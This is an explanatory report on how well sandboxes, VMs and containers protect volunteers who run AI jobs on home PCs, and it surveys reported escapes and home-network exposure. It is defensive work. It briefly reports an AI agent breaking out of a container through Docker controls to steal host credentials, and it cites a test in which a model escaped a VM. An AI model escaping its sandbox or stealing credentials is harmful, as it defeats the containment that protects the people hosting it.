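An ordinary VM protects the host from the guest, but the host can read everything in the guest's memory. Android 13, released in August 2022, introduced protected VMs, which also protect the guest from the host. A small hypervisor called pKVM runs Android itself as one of its VMs. Neither Android nor a protected VM can read the other's memory unless the owner of that memory shares it.

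To reach the volunteer's photographs, a malicious job in a protected VM would therefore have to find a bug in pKVM or in the software that connects the VM to Android. *AnBridge*, by Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, assumes that pKVM is trustworthy, citing its small size and other researchers' work to verify it. The paper excludes from its analysis attacks through malformed input and side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing. Android can still start and stop the VM.

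Moving an AI app into a protected VM takes work because the VM runs a cut-down version of Linux. Farina and colleagues found that about 36% of the low-level functions in TensorFlow Lite, a toolkit for running models on phones, use data that would stay on the Android side. They built a bridge between the VM and Android and tested it on a Pixel 7 Pro, where calls from the VM to high-level Android functions took 2% to 14% longer than without a VM.

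### BOINC's sandbox options

BOINC has long offered volunteers a sandbox that runs projects' programs under a dedicated account. According to BOINC's *Security issues in volunteer computing*, programs run this way cannot open files outside BOINC's own folder if the permissions are set correctly. BOINC says the sandbox is on by default on macOS and some versions of Linux, while IBM says it is on by default on every system except Windows. On Windows, the volunteer has to select an installation option called Protected Application Execution.

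The separate account keeps the tax return private, but a malicious program can still use the network and attack the kernel. Since programs from different projects share the account, one may also be able to tamper with another's files. BOINC stops jobs that use too much disk space, memory or processor time. This helps against faulty programs but would not stop one that copied a few documents.

BOINC can also run jobs in a VirtualBox virtual machine. *vbox image* explains that the virtual machine tries to mount the job's folder from the host when it starts, and shuts down if it can't do so within two minutes. Otherwise, it runs the program in the folder and then shuts down. The virtual machine needs access only to that folder and sometimes the project's folder, so a job would have to break out of VirtualBox to read the volunteer's other files, such as a tax return.

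Some projects can send the VM's disk image as an input file for a job. BOINC's code signing does not cover input files, so an intruder on the project's server could replace the image with a malicious one. VirtualBox would then be the volunteer's main protection.

On Windows, volunteers cannot use the separate account and VirtualBox together. LHC@home's *I installed BOINC in Windows with the "Protected Application Execution" option* explains that the restricted account cannot create or start VMs, so every job from this physics project fails. It advises reinstalling BOINC with the protection turned off. VirtualBox then runs with more of the volunteer's permissions, and an attacker who escaped from the VM could read the volunteer's tax return immediately. If the two protections worked together, that attacker would have access only to the restricted account, which holds little worth stealing.

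BOINC is moving from VirtualBox to containers. A volunteer in the forum thread *Docker/WLS vs VirtualBox* says that version 8.2.4, which came out in July 2025, was the first to support Docker officially. Another post in the thread quotes BOINC's developers as wanting to retire VirtualBox support. The Real Weasle (2025), in *Boinc 8.2.4*, reproduced a notice from the new version that calls Docker more efficient and easier to use, and strongly encourages volunteers to install it. According to BOINC's *Installing Docker*, Docker and VirtualBox are incompatible on Windows, so users there have to choose one. BOINC also supplies a ready-made Linux system for WSL with Podman, a free alternative to Docker.

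Moving from VirtualBox to containers in WSL seems to leave a Windows volunteer's files less protected. In VirtualBox, the Linux system around the job can access only one or two BOINC folders. Under WSL's default settings, the Linux system around the container can access the whole drive, so a job only has to escape the container to gain the same access.

Docker can also weaken the protection that BOINC's separate account provides on Linux. Docker normally relies on a background service with root powers, and BOINC's account needs permission to send it commands. Anyone with that permission can start a container that has access to the entire host disk. A malicious job that BOINC runs as an ordinary program under the same account could also do this. Docker has a "rootless" mode that avoids the problem, but the volunteer has to set it up.

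### Why AI jobs weaken the sandbox

Most AI jobs need the GPU, so a sandbox that blocks it is of little use to an AI network. An inference engine does its arithmetic by sending small programs and commands to the GPU's driver, part of which runs inside the kernel with full control of the computer. A container with GPU access sends its commands to the host's driver, so a bug in that driver may let the job take over the host even if the rest of the kernel is sound.

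BOINC volunteers have repeatedly had to give up isolation to use their GPUs. *boinc projects and gpu computing* (2014) told Windows users not to install BOINC in its protected mode, because BOINC could not detect the GPU in that mode. In 2022, a Linux user reported that jobs were failing on AMD GPUs. The discussion in Arch Linux's *OpenCL tasks error out on for all applications when using AMD GPUs* traced the failures to a security setting that BOINC's developers had added, and users could get the jobs working again by overriding it.

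Using a GPU from inside a VM was no easier. A moderator at the GPUGRID project, skgiven (2013), knew of no BOINC project that did it. Containers have made GPU access simpler, and BOINC's *BUDA overview* lists it among the features of BOINC's new Docker-based jobs.

Some developers would still prefer not to use a container. Machenschalk (2026), in *Linux Apps under Windows*, suggested running BOINC's Linux client directly in WSL, which would avoid the container's overhead and might make the GPU easier to reach. With WSL's default file sharing, a job could then read the volunteer's files, such as a tax return, without having to escape a sandbox.

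A VM can reach a GPU by passthrough or by sharing it with the host. In passthrough, the host stops using the GPU and gives the VM direct control of it. The guest runs its own driver, so a bug in that driver endangers only the guest. But a GPU can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the computer also needs an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts the GPU to the guest's memory. The IOMMU, the software that configures it and the GPU's firmware all become part of the barrier between guest and host. The host must also reset the GPU before using it again, in case the job left data or altered settings behind.

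GPU passthrough gives the strongest separation but suits few home computers. The volunteer cannot use the GPU for games or a display while the VM has it, so the computer usually needs a second one. Microsoft supports passthrough in Windows Server but not in home editions of Windows, and Apple's virtualisation software cannot give a VM direct access to a Mac's built-in GPU.

Sharing the GPU is much more convenient. In WSL2, the guest has a small driver that forwards commands to Windows, where the ordinary graphics driver runs them. The volunteer can keep using the screen, and several programs can use the GPU at once. But the forwarding software and the Windows driver must handle commands from a possibly malicious guest. A bug in either could let a job escape the VM even if Hyper-V's memory isolation has no flaw. VirtualBox's 3D graphics feature exposes the host in a similar way, and *user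 Security* lists it as an additional risk.

WebGPU gives web pages access to the GPU through the browser. A page submits its GPU programs in a special language, and the browser checks them, translates them for the local driver and adds tests that keep them from reading outside their own memory. The driver therefore receives a narrower range of commands than it would accept from a container. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the browser's checks or translator, or write a valid program that triggers a driver bug. WebGPU also limits how much memory a model can use and usually runs more slowly than an engine written for one make of GPU.

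The GPU driver is most exposed on a network like Salad, where customers can write GPU programs to attack it. On a network that accepts only prompts, the inference engine determines which GPU programs run, so a requester would usually have to take over the engine before attacking the driver.

### Five sandbox products compared

The amount of protection also varies between products of the same kind. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox use microVMs, Daytona uses containers, and gVisor uses a "userspace kernel", an ordinary program that imitates a Linux kernel. This program handles most of a job's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host's kernel.

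Andronchik and Lokhmakov made six measurements:

- **Attack surface:** how much of the host's kernel the sandbox uses, and how many of 14 features that past attacks exploited are open to a job.
- **Leakage:** how many of 28 tests reveal details of the host, such as its processor model.
- **Extra protection:** how many of seven additional Linux security features an operator can add.
- **Known flaws:** how many the public databases listed for each sandbox engine over 24 months.
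- **Updates:** how quickly fixes reach the product.
- **Fuzzing:** whether the engine's developers publicly test it with large amounts of random or malformed input.

The table gives some of the results. The system calls in the table are those the sandbox's own software made to the host's kernel while a job loaded two common Python packages.

| Product | Type | Different host system calls | Host details leaked | Known engine flaws | Engine version |
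|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2, including 1 possible escape | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2, both involving escape | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 41 | 2 | 3, none an escape | Current |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 4, all escapes | Current |

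Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the three types differ clearly on every architectural measure. The system calls and leaks support this, since microVMs used the fewest calls and leaked the least, Daytona used the most and leaked the most, and gVisor came in between. Daytona's leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let strangers recognise a volunteer's computer from one job to the next.

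The results for the 14 features do not fit the pattern: jobs could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. A simple count cannot rank the types of sandbox. The tie between microsandbox and Daytona is misleading, because a system call in microsandbox's microVM normally reaches the guest's kernel, while one in Daytona's container reaches the host's. The sample is also small, with only one container product and one userspace kernel. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several standard protections and prevents operators from restoring them, so its poor results partly reflect its developers' choices.

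The number of known flaws is even harder to interpret. Nobody has published a flaw in libkrun, the engine inside microsandbox, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it either, and they treat its safety as unmeasured. Cloud Hypervisor, the engine inside arrakis, has fuzzing tools for 18 of its parts, but its public test system only checks that the tools compile. One of those parts had a serious flaw that might have let a job escape, and an outside security researcher found it by hand.

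The Linux kernel had about 3,500 listed flaws over the same 24 months, compared with 11 for all five engines together. Most of the kernel flaws would not affect any particular computer, but a container is exposed to every flaw that a job can trigger in the host's kernel, while a VM keeps most such attacks inside the guest.

The projects differed most in how promptly they updated. The engines' developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's developers often released theirs months before the announcement. arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, since February 4, 2025, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers put out 12 newer releases. A fix for the possible escape had been available for only about a week of that time, and one for a serious leak of host files for about three months. E2B's default version for people who run it themselves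 had lacked a fix for a possible escape for at least 44 days. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, had all the recent fixes because it gets its container engine from Docker.

### From a Linux server to a home computer

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all their tests on one rented Linux server, using each product's default settings. The server had an AMD Ryzen 5 3600, a processor that many gamers own, so the results should apply reasonably well to a volunteer's Linux PC that runs the same software without a GPU.

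These results apply less directly to Windows and Mac computers. A container on those systems normally shares its kernel with a hidden Linux VM instead of with the host, so Daytona's results probably overstate the danger to the Windows or Mac kernel. They do not overstate the danger to personal files that the VM can open. MicroVMs on those systems also use different hypervisors from the one in the server test. *SideKernel* (2026) tested the usability of five microVM sandboxes on macOS, but not their resistance to attack. Microsandbox passed 12 of the 23 tests, and the two best products passed 19.

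For AI networks, the largest gap in these results is GPU testing. Adding a GPU could change the ranking, because it can connect even a well-isolated job to the host's driver. For example, gVisor has an optional feature that forwards commands to Nvidia's driver on the host. Turning it on exposes a large body of code that wasn't covered by the tests in which gVisor did well.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also assume that the person running the sandbox owns the computer and trusts everything except the job. In a volunteer network, the coordinator usually controls the sandbox and its updates, so a volunteer can keep Windows up to date and still run jobs in a sandbox engine that is more than a year old.

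## Which escapes to the host have been reported?

As of early December 2026, no public report shows a job or package escaping to the host on a volunteer AI network. Searches by name for Salad, BOINC and Vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent out their GPUs, found no confirmed case, and neither did a general search for escapes on volunteer networks. The result is less certain for Petals, Darkbloom, BeeNet, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, which only the general search covered. The Bittensor thefts did affect people in a network that pays for computing power, but the malicious packages didn't need to escape a sandbox to reach the keys.

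BOINC has been running for more than twenty years, and its known security problems are of a different kind from escapes to the host. In 2013 Alyssa Milburn listed several flaws in its software, including memory errors in code that read incoming data. In a message quoted in Seifried's *Re: Multiple vulnerabilities in BOINC* (2013), Milburn wrote that a client should be at risk only if it connected to a hostile server. Criminals later set up such servers. According to CyberMaterial's *SocGholish Malware Exploits BOINC Project* (2024), they installed the genuine BOINC client and a remote-control program on victims' computers, and used the client to collect information about those computers. Compass Security's *Vulnerabilities in BOINC Server* lists flaws that Raphaël Arrouas found in the coordinator's software, including ways to send unauthorised commands to a project's database.

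The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no escape has happened. Home computers have no security staff watching them, and a volunteer whose files were copied might never find out. Even experts may not know how to detect a past escape. When researchers published a serious VM escape in November 2026, no guidance existed for detecting past attempts, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). A company that discovered an escape on its own network would also have commercial reasons not to report it. Attackers may also have preferred cloud servers, which can hold hundreds of customers' data, to gaming PCs, which usually hold one family's.

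There is much more evidence of escapes from the kinds of containers and VMs that both these networks and data centres use. Criminals have escaped from some of them, researchers have demonstrated escapes from others, and a few claims of escapes remain unconfirmed.

### Attacks in the wild

In June 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that attackers were using a flaw catalogued as CVE-2022-0492 to get from containers to the host. Code running inside the container escapes through the part of the Linux kernel that limits a container's memory and processor time. Linux's developers fixed the flaw in 2022, so a volunteer's Linux PC is vulnerable only if it has missed years of updates.

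Sysdig, which sells container security software, observed another attack in 2026. An AI agent broke into a container that was running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python programs. The container's settings gave the agent access to Docker's controls, which it used to break out and read the host's password file and login keys. The escape required no bug in Docker or the kernel.

Updates would not protect a volunteer from an attack like this. The danger depends on whether the network's client gives its containers control of Docker. Few volunteers would think to check this. On Linux, BOINC's containers do not need that control, although ordinary jobs run under BOINC's account may have it.

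The agent also tried to exploit Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with the help of AI and disclosed it in April 2026. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017 and lets an ordinary program gain root powers, even from inside a container. A volunteer's Linux PC was therefore exposed until it received a fix, whether jobs ran in containers or under a separate account. Copy Fail was one of several such flaws, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* links to at least six separate announcements.

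### Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host computer's GPU, so a network that runs AI jobs in containers on Nvidia cards will usually need it. A container starts from an image, a package of files and settings. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how a malicious image could take over the host. The toolkit runs a setup program as root on the host whenever it prepares a container, and versions up to 1.17.7 let the image influence that program. The attack only required a host with one of these versions to start the image, so the attacker didn't need to reach the host over the internet.

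Researchers at the security company Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, on May 17, 2025, at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards people for breaking into well-known products. Nvidia announced it on July 15 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" on July 18. That was only a day after Wiz published its account, so it gives little idea of what attackers did later.

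Of the reported escapes, this one best matches how some volunteer networks work. Vast.ai's *FAQ Hosting* says that anyone can become a host and that customers run their own commands on the machines they rent. The company's *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* says these jobs run in Docker containers, so a host with an Nvidia card and an old toolkit was probably exposed. Salad's customers also build their own containers, but on a Windows PC the attacker would have landed in a hidden Linux VM first. A volunteer who accepted only prompts was at much less risk because the coordinator, not a stranger, chose the image.

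Wiz had found an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which let a container open the host's files. An attacker only needed to control the container image (Ben-Sasson, 2025, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*). Wiz's researchers used the flaw to break into more than ten cloud providers, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) compares three of the results. On Microsoft's Azure, the researchers could not reach any other customer. On Replicate, they reached a limited amount of data, and the company detected them. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they gained access to every customer's models, secrets and source code.

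The three providers had the same flaw, so the damage depended on what other barriers each had besides the container. A Linux volunteer who runs containers directly on the PC usually has no other barrier. Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a VM, rather than relying on containers alone.

### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) lets an attacker escape from a VM through a flaw in the Linux host's kernel rather than in the hypervisor. The attacker's code inside the VM sends specially made network packets, which often pass through the host's kernel on their way out. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the kernel did not properly check some of the information that the VM had attached to these packets before using it. The faulty code dates from 2008 and 2010. An attacker must already control a VM on the host, so nobody can exploit the flaw just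 by sending packets across the internet.

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw during a $1 million contest that the cloud company Vercel announced in August 2026. Vercel invited researchers to break out of the microVMs in which it runs customers' code. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that the search took three days and that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis under human direction.

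In its report on the contest, Vercel confirmed that the memory leak worked on its live service. Each packet could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). At that rate, a megabyte takes about 33,000 packets, which an ordinary computer can send in seconds. Yibelo also crashed the host and ran programs on it as root on Yibelo's own machines, which copied Vercel's setup, but did not claim to have done either on a live service. Vercel said no contestant had shown they could read a customer's files. Nobody has reported a real attack.

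Linux's developers had a deliberately partial fix by mid-October 2026. It adds a check at five places in the networking code, and Michael Tsirkin, the Red Hat engineer who wrote it, describes it as an extra layer of defence. On October 16, AlmaLinux, which makes a free version of Linux, was still asking users to help test its corrected kernels.

A volunteer on Linux would have been exposed if the network ran strangers' programs in VMs whose traffic passed through the kernel in this way. Firecracker, which Vercel and some AI sandboxes use, normally works like this. BOINC's VirtualBox jobs were probably not exposed. In VirtualBox's usual setup, the network code runs as an ordinary program and passes traffic on through the operating system's normal functions, as Project Zero's *thinking outside the box* (2025) explains. Windows and macOS hosts have different networking code and do not have this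 flaw, but an unpatched Linux VM running on them may have it.

### Januscape and other flaws in KVM

KVM is the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Researchers disclosed at least three ways to escape it in the second half of 2026, and the best known is Januscape (CVE-2026-53359). The attacker starts with root inside a VM, which is easy to get if the network lets requesters run whole programs there. The attack exploits a bug in KVM's memory management, which could keep using memory after releasing it. It also depends on nested virtualization, which lets a VM run its own VMs.

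Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found the Januscape flaw. It had been in the kernel since 2010 and affects both Intel and AMD processors, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026). The published demonstration crashes the host. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks.

Corrected versions of the kernel came out on July 4, two days before the public disclosure, but most people get their kernel from a Linux distribution such as Ubuntu. On July 11, the fix was still pending for every Ubuntu release (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). For at least five days, therefore, the flaw and a way to crash computers with it were public, and volunteers on Ubuntu had no update to install. Those who knew they were at risk could protect themselves by turning off nested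 virtualization.

In August 2026 Kim disclosed another flaw, Zapscape, in the same part of KVM. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, it dates from 2020 and lets root in a VM take control of the host. Some versions of Linux let every account use KVM, so an ordinary program outside a VM may also be able to exploit the flaw to gain an administrator's powers. On those systems, running BOINC jobs under a separate account might not have protected the volunteer.

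The flaw published in November, CVE-2026-99312, affects only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization. KVM confines each VM with a table listing the parts of the host's memory it may use. In some circumstances, the processor kept using a table after the kernel had discarded it. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security and other researchers rented a VM from DigitalOcean and read about 127 GB of the server's memory from inside it, which could have included other customers' data. They also succeeded in changing the host's memory, but tested this only on their own server.

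According to The Hacker News, nobody has reported an attack that used this flaw. A 2022 security fix introduced it. KVM's developers learned of the flaw on October 21 and had a fix on November 2. Corrected kernels came out on November 17, one day before Terra Security published its analysis. The Linux kernel's security team rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's preliminary rating is 5.6 because it believes an attacker could only crash the host.

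A volunteer's Linux PC may be more vulnerable to these KVM flaws than a cloud server. Many of the providers the researchers surveyed had left nested virtualization off on AMD machines, but current Linux kernels turn it on by default, and many gamers own AMD processors. An attack would still require the VM software to offer nested virtualization to the VM. VirtualBox normally uses its own hypervisor instead of KVM, so these flaws would not have endangered most BOINC volunteers who ran VM jobs.

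AI models can attack VMs as well as help researchers find flaws in them. Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a cyber-capable model escaped from an ordinary VM in a test.

### VirtualBox

Escapes from VirtualBox have also been reported. *CVE-2024-21115* (Gallagher, 2024) describes one that won a prize at Pwn2Own. Code inside the VM exploited a memory error in the simulated graphics card, which runs on the host. The exploit worked with the default graphics setting for Linux. Oracle, which develops VirtualBox, fixed the error in April 2024. A malicious project, or an intruder on a project's server, could have exploited the error by sending a VM job to a BOINC volunteer who had not yet updated VirtualBox.

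In December 2025, Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, published a detailed account of another VirtualBox escape, but the flaw it describes, CVE-2017-3558, is more than eight years old.

Oracle now issues security updates monthly. Its September 2026 update included 19 patches for VirtualBox, according to the Japanese news site 窓の杜 in *Oracle、月例のセキュリティ更新「CSPU」を実施* (2026). In October, the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, listed versions 7.2.16 and 7.2.20 as affected by further flaws in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Oracle Virtualization* (2026). Neither source establishes that any of these flaws allows an escape, but a volunteer who installs VirtualBox for one project and then forgets about it may be missing security fixes within weeks.

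### Docker Desktop on Windows and Mac

On a Windows PC, a container escape normally leads into Docker Desktop's hidden Linux VM. *Cracking the Isolation*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes five methods its researchers found for getting from that VM to Windows. An attacker who controls the VM, for example after escaping from a container, can use these methods to run programs on Windows with the current user's permissions.

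A Windows volunteer who runs strangers' containers in Docker Desktop has the setup that Trend Micro studied. An attacker may not need Trend Micro's methods to get the volunteer's documents, because WSL2's default file sharing may already expose them. The methods matter more to an attacker who wants to install software on Windows or keep access after the job ends. CVE-2025-9074, a Docker Desktop vulnerability covered by Enterprise Security Tech, was mainly a failure of network rules.

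Docker Desktop can run AI models on a Mac, and it keeps the inference engine in a sandbox that restricts what the engine can use. The sandbox allowed too much, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). An attacker who could already run code inside the sandbox could escape and act with the user's permissions. Docker has released a fix, and the advisory came out on July 23, 2026.

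A requester who could only send prompts would first have needed a flaw in the inference engine. No volunteer network is known to use Docker's model runner, and Darkbloom supplies its own program. But the Docker flaw involved a mistake in a list of permissions, and any network that writes its own sandbox rules could make the same mistake.

### Claims without confirmation

The University of Wisconsin–Madison confirms that an ordinary user inside a container can use the kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362 to gain root on the host and that code for doing so is public, but it found no reports of attacks. A blog post by the security company Gridinsoft is titled *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*, which suggests that criminals have used the flaw, though the title may refer only to the public code. The kernel versions that fixed Januscape also fixed this flaw.

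Another claim concerns VirtualBox. Oracle's description of CVE-2026-71151, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-71151* (2026), says that a successful attack could expose all the data VirtualBox can access. It also calls the attack difficult, gives it a severity of 5.6 and does not say whether it can start inside a VM. A researcher's post on X says that it can, using Retbleed, which extracts secrets through a processor weakness. If so, the attack would be an escape that reads the host's data without running code on the host.

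Some claims about well-established flaws go further than the evidence. Arnold mentions reports of a complete Januscape attack, but the public demonstration only crashes the host. Yibelo says PwnEscape also works against many other hypervisors, but is withholding the full details of how it takes over a host.

### The reported cases compared

The table ranks the cases by strength of evidence, starting with real attacks. It lists the volunteers who would have been at risk before the fix if a network had sent them a hostile job. All of these attacks except the macOS flaw, which required control of the inference engine, start with code or an image chosen by the attacker. Volunteers who accept only prompts would therefore have been safe from them unless the attacker found another flaw first.

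| Case | What failed | Evidence | Fix | Volunteers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-0492 | Container limits in the Linux kernel | Attacks in the wild | 2022 | Linux users without recent updates |
| Attack seen by Sysdig | Container settings | Attack in the wild | Safer settings | Anyone whose client gives containers control of Docker |
| Copy Fail | Linux kernel | An attacker tried it | 2026 | Linux users |
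| CVE-2024-0132 | Nvidia's toolkit | Demonstrated on live clouds | 2024 | Nvidia owners who ran strangers' containers |
| PwnEscape | Host's networking code | Memory leak on a live cloud; takeover in a laboratory | October 2026 | Linux users who ran strangers' VMs |
| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM on AMD processors | Memory read on a live cloud; memory changed in a laboratory | November 2026 | Linux users with AMD processors and nested virtualization |
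| CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia's toolkit | Demonstrated at a contest | July 2025 | Nvidia owners who ran strangers' containers |
| CVE-2024-21115 | VirtualBox's simulated graphics card | Demonstrated at a contest | April 2024 | BOINC users who ran VM jobs |
| Januscape | KVM | Public code crashes the host | July 2026 | Linux users with nested virtualization |
| WSL2 escapes | Docker Desktop's hidden VM | Demonstrated by researchers | – | Windows users who ran strangers' containers |
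| Docker's model runner | Inference engine's sandbox | Flaw that Docker fixed | July 2026 | Mac users, if a network used it |
| CVE-2026-53362 | Linux kernel | Public code; attacks unconfirmed | July 2026 | Linux users who ran strangers' containers |
| CVE-2026-71151 | VirtualBox | Flaw confirmed; escape unconfirmed | August 2026 | Possibly BOINC users who ran VM jobs |

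## Can a job reach the volunteer's home network?

A job inside a VM with no security flaws may still be able to contact the volunteer's router, printer or other laptops. The VM isolates the job from the host's memory and files, but most VMs also have a virtual network card because many jobs need to download data and return results. Traffic from that card passes through the volunteer's computer onto the home network, where devices tend to accept connections from one another. An attacker therefore doesn't need to exploit the hypervisor or kernel flaws used in the reported escapes to reach the printer.

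### From 10.0.2.15 to 192.168.1.20

Suppose the volunteer's PC has the address 192.168.1.10 on the home network, the router 192.168.1.1, and a laptop that shares files 192.168.1.20. These are private addresses, which millions of homes reuse and do not work across the internet. The job runs in a VirtualBox VM on the PC. By default, VirtualBox connects a VM through network address translation (NAT), the method that lets all the devices in a home share one internet address. According to Oracle, the VM gets the address 10.0.2.15, and a gateway at 10.0.2.2 handles its traffic to other networks. The gateway is part of VirtualBox.

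When the job opens a connection to the laptop, the following happens:

1. The VM's operating system compares 192.168.1.20 with its own address. Everything on its own network starts with 10.0.2, so it sends the packet to the gateway.
2. VirtualBox takes the data out of the packet and asks the host to send it to 192.168.1.20, as any other program on the PC might.
3. The host is on the same network as the laptop and sends the data straight there. To the laptop, the connection comes from 192.168.1.10, the volunteer's own PC.
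4. The laptop replies to the PC, and VirtualBox repackages the reply for 10.0.2.15.

A job that connects to the laptop may still need a password to access its files. But the job's traffic is indistinguishable from the volunteer's, so if the laptop gives the PC access without a password, the job gets access too.

NAT does much more to stop attacks on a VM than attacks from it. Oracle's *Virtual Networking* calls NAT the most secure way to attach a VM to a network, which is fair for attacks on the VM. The laptop cannot open a connection to the VM unless the owner sets up port forwarding, which passes chosen incoming connections to the VM.

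In bridged mode, the VM joins the home network as a separate device. The router gives it its own address, say 192.168.1.30, and the job can contact a laptop on the network directly. VirtualBox exchanges the VM's packets with the physical network card without using the PC's network software, so a firewall on the PC may never check them. Other devices in the home can also start connections to the VM.

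Host-only mode creates a private network containing just the host and its VMs. A VM at 192.168.56.101 cannot reach a home device at 192.168.1.20 unless the owner has set the PC to forward traffic between the two networks. The job can still attack any program on the host that accepts connections from the VM.

| Mode | Address the laptop would record | Can the job reach the laptop? | Can the job reach the internet? | Can the laptop contact the VM first? |
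|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 192.168.1.10 (the PC) | Yes | Yes | Only with port forwarding |
| Bridged | 192.168.1.30 (the VM) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host-only | None | No | No | No |

BOINC's VirtualBox jobs use NAT, which still lets a job reach other devices on the volunteer's home network. A volunteer at the physics project LHC@home found that jobs started much faster in bridged mode, but each new job went back to NAT. A developer replied in *Setting VM's network adapter to Bridge instead of NAT* (2021) that BOINC's wrapper program sets the mode and volunteers cannot change it. This prevents volunteers from accidentally exposing the VM to the rest of their home network.

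Many jobs don't need a network connection. Crystal Pellet (2015), in *Vbox Wrapper Updates*, quotes commands the wrapper uses to give a VM a NAT card and then unplug its virtual cable. The VM can still exchange files with BOINC's client through the shared folder.

NAT can also expose programs on the host that accept connections only from the same computer. Such programs often don't require a password, because their developers assume that nobody else can reach them. According to Oracle's manual, a VM can reach them through the gateway address, 10.0.2.2. VirtualBox 7 closed this path by default for new VMs, as cvila84 (2022) reported in *Minikube VM cannot access anymore to host loopback interface through NAT* after losing a connection that depended on it. A VM can still use 192.168.1.10 to reach a program that accepts connections from the whole home network.

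### Which rule would block the connection

A rule inside the VM is of little use, because an attacker with root there can delete it. The rule has to work outside the VM and match the traffic as it looks at that point. With NAT, a rule on the PC that blocked 10.0.2.15 would do nothing, since VirtualBox sends the job's data under the PC's own address. The rule should instead stop the VirtualBox program from connecting to private addresses, which fall into three ranges:

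- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255

The last range includes the laptop, so the connection in the example would fail. It also includes the router, which usually looks up internet names for every device in the home. The job would lose access to websites unless the owner allowed those lookups or gave the VM a different name server. The rule also needs a counterpart for IPv6, the newer address system, because a laptop may have an IPv6 address that none of these ranges covers.

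The home router usually can't block a job from reaching other devices on the home network. Its firewall checks traffic between the home and the internet, but traffic between two devices in the home normally passes through unchecked. The router can block that traffic if the owner puts the volunteer machine on a separate network, which is also the most dependable protection for a bridged VM.

Docker also uses NAT, so containers on a Linux PC can reach the laptop by default. They are a little easier to block, because the kernel's firewall can check a container's packets before their source address is replaced.

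QEMU, another program for running VMs, has a simpler option called "restrict", which cuts a VM off from both the host and the outside world. In *netdev user,restrict=on prevents forwarded ports from being accessed from other systems*, a user complains that it also blocked a connection deliberately forwarded into the VM. An inference engine may not need such connections, because the network's client can run outside the VM, receive prompts from the coordinator and pass them in through a direct channel that connects to nothing else.

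### When a prompt can cause a connection

A requester who supplies a whole program chooses what it connects to. Someone who sends only a prompt normally can't, because the engine only does arithmetic on the text. However, some engines fetch content that the requester specifies, such as an image whose web address is in the prompt. If that address belongs to the volunteer's router, the engine may contact the router and include the result in its answer.

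Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. On March 30, 2026, Docker fixed a flaw of this type, CVE-2026-33990, in the part of its model runner that contacts online model registries. A volunteer network can avoid the image problem by making requesters send the image itself instead of its address.

### Encrypted overlays between peers

Some volunteer networks also connect their members' devices to one another, which creates another way into the home network. Mesh LLM does this with an overlay, a software-defined network that runs on top of the internet. The overlay wraps each message in ordinary internet packets and sends them to another member's device, which unwraps them.

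VirtualBox's UDP tunnel networking is a basic overlay that joins VMs on different computers. Oracle's manual says that it forwards packets from any sender to the VM, so anyone who can reach the right port can send the VM traffic. An encrypted overlay is stricter because each device has its own key and discards packets from devices whose keys it does not accept.

To get past home routers, an overlay starts every connection from inside the home, as BOINC's client does. Systems differ in the details, but a typical one works like this:

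1. Each device opens an outbound connection to a server and registers its public key. The router lets replies to that connection back in.
2. When two devices need to communicate, the server tells each of them the other's internet address, and both send packets at about the same time. Each router then treats the packets arriving from the other home as replies.
3. If this fails, both devices send their packets through a relay. The relay cannot read messages that the devices have encrypted for each other, but its operator can learn which devices communicate, when and how much.

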